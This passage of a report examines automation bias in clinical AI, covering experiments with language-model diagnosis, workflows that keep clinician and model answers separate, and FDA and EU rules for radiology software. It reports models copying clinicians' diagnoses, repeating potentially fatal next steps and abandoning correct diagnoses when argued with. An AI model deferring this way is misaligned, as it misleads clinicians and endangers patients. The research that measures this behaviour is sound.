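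Expert input raised inclusion of the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and the gain was significant in every setting. Part of this gain comes from copying. The expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, so a model that copied the whole list would score 100% without any reasoning. Suppose a model working alone includes the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases. If it then copies a random two-thirds of the expert's diagnoses that it had left out, it adds the right one in about 20 of the other 30 cases. Random copying alone would therefore produce roughly the average gain.

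The answers show signs of such copying. After the model saw the expert's list, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with it rose from 66% to 94%. For next steps, the share rose from 20% to 54%. Repeating a clinician's own diagnosis back to her is of little use. Expert input also led to the right diagnosis being ranked first more often in all 21 settings. Simple copying explains this less well, but Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning.

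The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated the harm that each poor next step could cause. On average across settings, the models repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps and 32% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of 20 answers. Keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 answers cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated to 5%, but kept only 73% of the helpful steps.

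### Arguing with the model

Clinicians can argue with a language model when they disagree with it, but not with a mark on a mammogram. Lopez and colleagues tested how models respond by arguing for the right diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one.

| | Switched to the right diagnosis | Gave up the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
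| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o changed its answer in response to almost any argument, so the change is not evidence that the clinician is right. The models in the bottom two rows are more useful as a check on a mistaken clinician. They also rarely change a wrong answer when a clinician corrects them, but this may matter less, because a clinician who is right can keep her own diagnosis.

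It is hard to give clinicians general advice on how to phrase a disagreement with a model, because models respond differently to the same change in wording. When a wrong argument included reasons, GPT-5 without reasoning was more likely to give up the right diagnosis (46%, against 17% when no reasons were given), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less likely to do so (43%, against 74%).

The researchers added a statement to the clinician's input that she was not confident in her reasoning. In all three models they tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input while keeping the benefit of expert input. A clinician who is confidently wrong would not write such a statement, so the software would have to add it every time. Neither this statement nor the researchers' other prompts reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

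### Separate answers, then a comparison

Software can protect the model's independence more simply by not sending it the clinician's draft. The clinician can also work without seeing the model's answer. Combining the two gives a workflow in which both sides commit separately:

1. The clinician records her leading diagnosis, the alternatives and her next steps.
2. The software sends the model only the facts of the case, in a new conversation.
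3. The software stores both answers before the clinician or the model has access to the other's.
4. The screen shows which diagnoses and next steps appear on both lists and which on only one, with the evidence for and against each.
5. The clinician keeps or revises her answer.

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" order for models that conform easily to the clinician's opinion, in which she asks for the model's list before she enters her own reasoning. This keeps her opinion from influencing the list, but the list can influence her if she reads it before forming an opinion. Hiding the list until she has answered avoids both problems. The model can run in the background while she works, so she doesn't have to wait for it.

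The second step is difficult because the facts of a case usually hint at what the clinician suspects. A referral that reads "rule out pulmonary embolism" reveals the suspicion directly, and so does a blood test that doctors order mainly to rule out that condition. Software could remove the clinician's written assessment from the notes, but the notes would still lack answers to any questions she didn't ask.

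Anchoring can return at the fourth step if the same model writes the comparison, because it then sees the clinician's draft. Lopez and colleagues warn that combining the two views always carries this risk. The model might omit an objection it had raised before seeing the draft, and leaving its original list on the screen would let the clinician notice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model failed to display the joint analysis in 10% of AI-second cases, so a hospital would do better to display the two lists with ordinary software than to rely on a prompt.

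The layout of the comparison affects whether clinicians use it. In a study by Rahdari and colleagues, clinicians examined the AI's reasoning more critically when it was laid out visually than when it appeared in a chat. The clinicians disliked probabilities and screens with nested layers. A single table of the two lists would probably suit them better than a long conversation.

Several experiments already contain parts of this workflow:

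| | Clinician answered before seeing the AI's answer | Model answered without seeing the clinician's |
|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | No | Yes |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Yes | No |
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians gained a great deal from an independent model, but they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when it was wrong. Keeping the two answers separate improves the information clinicians receive but does not ensure that they weigh it well.

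### Specialists who diagnosed first

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in harder cases. They built PULSE, which combines a language model with searches of the medical literature, and tested it on 82 cases of hormonal disease, many of them rare. Its leading diagnosis was right in 57% of cases, compared with 66% for a senior specialist and 35% for junior specialists.

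Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then saw the output of the PULSE system and diagnosed the case again. PULSE had worked only from the case, so its output and the specialists' first diagnoses were independent. The specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, and all five had more correct diagnoses the second time.

The specialists also changed some correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues describe these changes as rare, but the percentages they report imply otherwise. One specialist was right on 34 cases at first and corrected 17 of the other 48, which would have made 51 if every correct diagnosis had been kept. Nobody in the group finished with more than 46, so this specialist must have given up at least 5 of the 34 correct diagnoses (15%). Another was right on 29 at first and corrected 25 of the other 53, which would have made 54, and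 so must have given up at least 8 of the 29 (28%).

In a second group, three junior specialists and three residents could see the system's output from the start. They followed it less closely than those who diagnosed first, the opposite of the result with the veterinary radiologists. They and PULSE were both right or both wrong on 63% to 88% of cases, compared with 85% to 94% for those who diagnosed first.

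| Leading diagnosis correct | Range |
|---|---|
| Junior specialists, diagnosed first | 48% to 56% |
| Junior specialists, AI from the start | 45% to 60% |
| Residents, AI from the start | 49% to 62% |
| PULSE alone | 57% |

None of the specialists who diagnosed first did better than PULSE alone, while at least one specialist and one resident in the other group did. This may be because those who diagnosed first had already finished their own reasoning, so on their second attempt they mostly decided whether to accept the system's answer. They also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they had been right on only about a third of the cases.

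The two groups contained different people, only 11 in total, so individual differences could explain much of the contrast. Still, the result suggests that clinicians who commit to a diagnosis may not defend it as firmly as the veterinary radiologists did. These specialists deferred much more readily to the system, which was right more often than they were on the rare diseases they faced.

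## What regulators allow each kind of AI reading to do

Researchers can show an AI result before or after a clinician decides, depending on the experiment, but a company that sells diagnostic AI has to choose one arrangement and describe it on the product's label. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews that description and the evidence behind it before most image-reading products go on sale.

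### Intended use

A product's intended use specifies who may use it, on which patients, and at what point in the reading. For example, PowerLook Tomo Detection is for radiologists to use while they read breast tomosynthesis examinations from one model of General Electric scanner, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017).

A product's intended use depends on more than the wording of its label. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the online US regulation, defines it as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the label. The FDA can infer that intent from advertisements, staff statements or the product's design. A company that advertised a second-read product as showing its marks from the start of a reading could therefore create a new intended use that the FDA has not reviewed. But a company does not create one merely by knowing that clinicians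 use its product in an unapproved way.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A class III device generally needs premarket approval, which requires the company to prove that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices need only 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", a list of requirements for that type of device.

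### Five categories

| Category | What the software does | When a reader sees the result | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-read detection | Marks suspicious regions | After an unaided read | ImageChecker, 1998 | Readers do better with it |
| Concurrent detection | Marks or highlights suspicious regions | At any time during the reading | PowerLook Tomo Detection, 2017 | Readers are faster and not much less accurate |
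| Diagnosis aid | Assesses a lesion | As the label's reading protocol describes | QuantX, 2017 | Readers do better with it |
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to a possibly urgent scan | Before the ordinary reading | CuraRad-ICH, 2020 | Urgent scans reach a reader sooner |
| Autonomous diagnosis | Gives a result without a specialist | No specialist reads the image first | IDx-DR, 2018 | The AI is accurate alone |

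Second-read and concurrent detection now fall under the same rule. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved several kinds of detection software from class III to class II. The company must show that readers perform better with the product when they follow its instructions. The improvement must be in measures of diagnostic accuracy, so a saving in time would not seem to be enough. The label must describe the intended reading protocol, and the product may not recommend a diagnosis.

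The rule for diagnosis aids, in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, also requires better reader performance and a description of the reading protocol. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device records, describes one such product for breast ultrasound. The physician selects the lesion, and the software places it in one of four categories, from benign to probably malignant. Like a region query, this leaves the search to the physician. But she sees the AI's category while still deciding how suspicious the lesion is, so it can anchor her judgment. Another regulatory category covers products that both detect and diagnose.

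### From second reader to concurrent reader

The FDA approved ImageChecker, an early CAD product for mammography, in June 1998. According to the approval in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database, the software points out suspicious regions to the radiologist after she has completed her initial reading. The FDA used the same wording for another product, MammoReader, in 2002. Both products were meant to catch what radiologists had overlooked, so the radiologist had to finish her own reading first.

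But a second read adds time to every case, which became a bigger drawback with newer techniques such as tomosynthesis and automated breast ultrasound, which produce many images of each breast. In November 2016, the FDA (2016) approved QVCAD to help readers search automated ultrasound images of dense breasts whose mammograms had looked normal or benign. QVCAD was the first CAD system with premarket approval for concurrent reading, according to the manufacturer's announcement in Imaging Technology News (2016). In a University of Chicago study, QVCAD cut reading time by 33% while maintaining accuracy, according to a company release in DOTmed, *Concurrent-read AI system from QView Medical reduces ABUS exam interpretation time* (2018).

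PowerLook followed in March 2017. At the time, the FDA knew of no other concurrent CAD for mammography or tomosynthesis. Twenty radiologists read 240 cases, 61 of them with cancer, both with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The study had two goals, and the company had to meet both:

- Reading time had to be shorter with the software.
- Accuracy had to be no more than slightly worse. The researchers measured it by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random case without cancer. The study had to rule out a drop of 0.05 or more.

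Regulators therefore allowed concurrent reading for breast tomosynthesis based on evidence about speed and overall accuracy. The study had no second-read group, so it could not show whether seeing the AI result from the start made readers more likely to accept its errors.

The study included 61 cancers, 13 of which showed only as calcifications. PowerLook highlights masses and other soft-tissue densities but not calcifications. It also missed 4 of the other 48 cancers in a test of the software alone, which had the same numbers of each type of cancer and so probably used the same cases. If the cases were the same, readers had no AI highlight on 17 of the 61 cancers. Separate results for those 17 could have shown whether the software drew attention away from them, but both of the study's main goals covered all the cases together.

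The label addresses this risk with a warning that the software may miss lesions, so radiologists need to review the whole set of images. The FDA also warned that the highlighting the software blends into the image could obscure other areas of interest.

### When a reader study hides the AI's errors

The FDA does not ask companies to report readers' results separately for cases where a detection product was wrong. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guide to reader studies of such products, recommends reporting results overall and by factors such as lesion type, lesion size and scanner. The rules for detection software and diagnosis aids call for results by similar subgroups, and neither lists AI errors.

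An overall improvement in sensitivity can hide a serious loss among the cancers that the AI misses. Suppose a study has 60 cancers, and the AI marks 50 of them. Without AI, a reader finds 40 of those 50 and 6 of the 10 that the AI misses. With AI, she finds 45 of the 50 but only 4 of the 10. Her overall sensitivity rises from 77% to 82%, so the company can truthfully report that readers do better with its product. It does not have to mention that she finds a third fewer of the cancers the AI missed.

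The guidance also advises against adding cases to a study based on how the AI performed on them. This prevents a company from choosing cases its product gets right, but it also rules out the Nottingham team's method of measuring automation bias, which was to include many AI errors on purpose. A company that follows the advice may have too few AI errors to estimate automation bias precisely.

Even so, a rough estimate would take little extra work, because the company already has the AI's output and every reader's answer for each case and would only need to count them separately. For the subgroups it does recommend, the FDA accepts results from too few cases to reach statistical significance, unless the company makes a specific claim about a subgroup. The FDA could treat AI errors the same way.

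In the guidance, the FDA pays more attention to the ways a second-read study can overstate a product's benefit. A reader who sees the AI result straight after her unaided read gets extra time on the case. She may also report too little at first because she knows the AI result is coming, much like the reduced first search described earlier. The FDA suggests leaving some randomly chosen cases without AI and telling the reader which ones only after she has finished her unaided read.

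Under the FDA's companion guidance on 510(k) submissions, a company may be able to skip a new reader study by testing the new software alone on the same cases as the older product. The new version has to perform better, for instance by finding more lesions without more false marks, and its marks have to look similar to the older product's and fall in similar places. The FDA expects companies to use this option mostly for updates. Testing the software alone spares companies a slow and expensive study, but it doesn't show whether readers who trust the better version more will also accept more of its remaining errors.

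### What triage software may display

Triage software has the strictest limits on what it may show. The rule, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, allows it to notify clinicians that a scan needs prompt review, but not to mark or point to any location on the original image. It also may not remove a case from the reading queue, so every scan still gets its ordinary reading. The FDA (2020) cleared one such product, CuraRad-ICH, in April 2020.

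Companies that make triage software must show that it triages effectively, for example by shortening the wait before a clinician reviews a flagged scan, and must report how accurate the algorithm is on its own. They do not have to show that readers become more accurate, because the software is not supposed to influence the diagnosis. Unlike the rules for detection and diagnosis aids, the triage rule does not require the label to describe a reading protocol.

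But a radiologist who opens a scan because of an alert already knows the AI's answer. Keeping marks off the image lets her search freely, though she may still expect to find something. The rule does not require anyone to test whether that expectation leads to false alarms, or whether she searches less carefully when there is no alert.

Triage can also do harm without influencing anyone's judgement. Suppose a radiologist spends six minutes on each scan, and a patient with a brain bleed is fifth in the queue. The radiologist will open that scan after 24 minutes. If the AI misses the bleed and moves four later scans ahead of it, the patient waits 48 minutes.

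"Triage" has a narrower meaning here than in the Swedish screening trial, where the AI's score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram. An American company could not use either the triage rule or the rule for detection software to sell software that leaves normal examinations unread, as in Córdoba. In its 510(k) guidance, the FDA puts software that identifies scans needing no human review in a separate group and tells companies to ask the agency what evidence it would need.

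### Stroke software outside its label

In April 2022, the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) warned hospitals that some clinicians might not know the intended use of stroke triage software that looks for a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. Fierce Biotech names Viz.ai and RapidAI as makers of such products. The FDA warned that using these products for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. It also reminded clinicians that a patient may have a blockage even if the software sends no alert, and that some products do not check every large artery.

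In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggests that stroke teams that rely on AI beyond its labeled use may be trying to do the right thing under tight time constraints. A neurologist who has to decide quickly whether to call in a surgical team could easily take the lack of an alert to mean the scan is negative, before a radiologist has read it.

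The FDA did not announce a recall or order any change to the software. It said it was working with manufacturers to inform clinicians, and it encouraged hospitals to report harm. Its power over off-label use is limited because, as BioWorld notes, clinicians are still free to use a product this way. A company does not create a new intended use just by knowing about the off-label use. In many cases, then, neither the clinician nor the company breaks an FDA rule.

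### Diagnosis without a specialist

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first product to screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the image. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either reports more than mild diabetic retinopathy and recommends seeing an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends screening again in 12 months.

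Since no specialist reads the photographs first, the evidence is about the AI's own accuracy. In its announcement, the FDA reported a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites, in which the software was right for 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 95 others unnecessarily. An eye specialist would correct the unnecessary referrals, but the missed patients would usually wait until their next screening.

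The intended use limits this risk by covering only adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. In this arrangement, the software could neither harm a reader's judgement nor benefit from it.

### Language models and the 2026 guidance

Some diagnostic software needs no FDA review, because in 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

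AI that reads mammograms or CT scans fails the first condition, so the revision does not change its regulatory status. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a written case could qualify for the exemption, depending on what its maker intends it to do and how the model presents its answers.

The 2022 guidance treated automation bias as one reason software might be doing more than supporting a decision. The new version drops that discussion, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. But under the fourth condition, the FDA will still consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, National Law Review reports. The new guidance also still warns that clinicians may rely too much on software, especially when they are in a hurry, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

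In the guidance, the FDA also allows software to give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but it doesn't explain how it will decide when that is the case. In the 2022 version, it suggested that a single answer was more likely than a list of options to cause automation bias. That may be wrong, since lists seemed to mislead radiologists more than single answers did in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

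Even when the fourth condition is met, a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may misjudge it, as physicians seem to have done with the cited passages in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues.

### The petition to exempt radiology AI

In October 2025, the AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let experienced manufacturers sell new radiology AI without 510(k) clearance. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) opened the request to public comment that December. The request covered detection software, diagnosis aids, products that do both, and triage software. A company that already had clearance for one product could have launched others of the same type if it met conditions that included a plan to monitor them after sale.

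Supporters of the exemption argued that American rules are slow, burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing software. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petitioners complained that manufacturers often offer American hospitals only part of a product, cleared for a few narrow tasks. If the missing parts are accurate, patients lose the benefit of using them.

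The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the requested exemption for radiology AI devices would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that most of the more than 45 comments opposed the exemption and that the FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026.

The FDA had evidence that experienced companies do not always test their products well. Carey reports that the agency examined all the 510(k) submissions for one type of CAD over several years and found that reviewers had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had brought CAD products to market before.

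The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily notice CAD errors. On a screening mammogram, a radiologist often cannot tell a true mark from a false one without a biopsy, and the AI may contribute to a wrong diagnosis before anyone discovers the error. For companies that want to update their software faster, the FDA recommended change control plans, which describe future changes and how the company will test them, and which the FDA reviews in advance.

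### European duties of human oversight

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the manufacturer's statement of what a product is for, which it calls the "intended purpose". Software that informs diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. Unlike the American rules, the regulation does not list categories of reading, so the manufacturer describes the workflow and supports it with clinical evidence.

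The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical software that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of "automation bias", their tendency to over-rely on it.

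The Act does not require an unaided read or any particular reading order. A manufacturer might try to comply with a paragraph of warnings, or it could build software that hides the AI result until the clinician has decided. Warnings alone would probably achieve little if clinicians respond to them as radiologists did to the videos about AI's pitfalls.

The Act places more duties on hospitals than the FDA does. Organisations that use high-risk AI must follow its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A European hospital that used triage software to rule out strokes, contrary to its instructions, could therefore be breaking the law itself.

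These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted would have applied them from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed that the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices. If the second proposal became law as written, Article 14 would affect diagnostic AI only through later changes to the medical device rules.

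### Can a label control how a radiologist reads?

Before a product reaches the hospital, its label determines which workflow the company has to test and what its salespeople may promise. A second-read label also gives the company good reason to build a viewer that hides the AI's marks at first. Most people keep a program's default settings, so this default may affect more readings than any instruction in the manual.

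Once the software is in use, nobody checks whether a radiologist looks first at the images or at the software's marks. The American rule requires companies to describe the reading protocol, but not to build software that enforces it. A radiologist can open a second-read product's marks immediately if the viewer allows it. With a concurrent product, she may choose to read the images unaided before looking at the marks, though the label does not require it.

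When the FDA wrote its 2020 rule for detection software, one commenter asked it to require regular retraining in the proper reading protocol and to require data on how products performed after sale. The FDA refused both requests. It recognised misuse by physicians as a risk, but considered training and labelling enough to control it. It also said it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years.

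Ten years without reports is weak evidence that radiologists were using CAD as intended. Hospitals report a device when they think it has malfunctioned or hurt someone. A radiologist who skips her unaided read and misses a cancer that CAD left unmarked may never learn that skipping the read contributed to the miss, and CAD that misses some cancers is working as labeled. The FDA's own reasons for refusing the petition in 2026 support this objection, because errors that users cannot readily detect will produce few reports.

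Checking would have to happen in the hospital. The American College of Radiology (ACR), in its comments on the petition, described plans to accredit radiology practices partly on how they oversee AI before, during and after its introduction. An inspector could compare the time of each provisional decision with the time the AI result appeared, but only if the viewer logs both.
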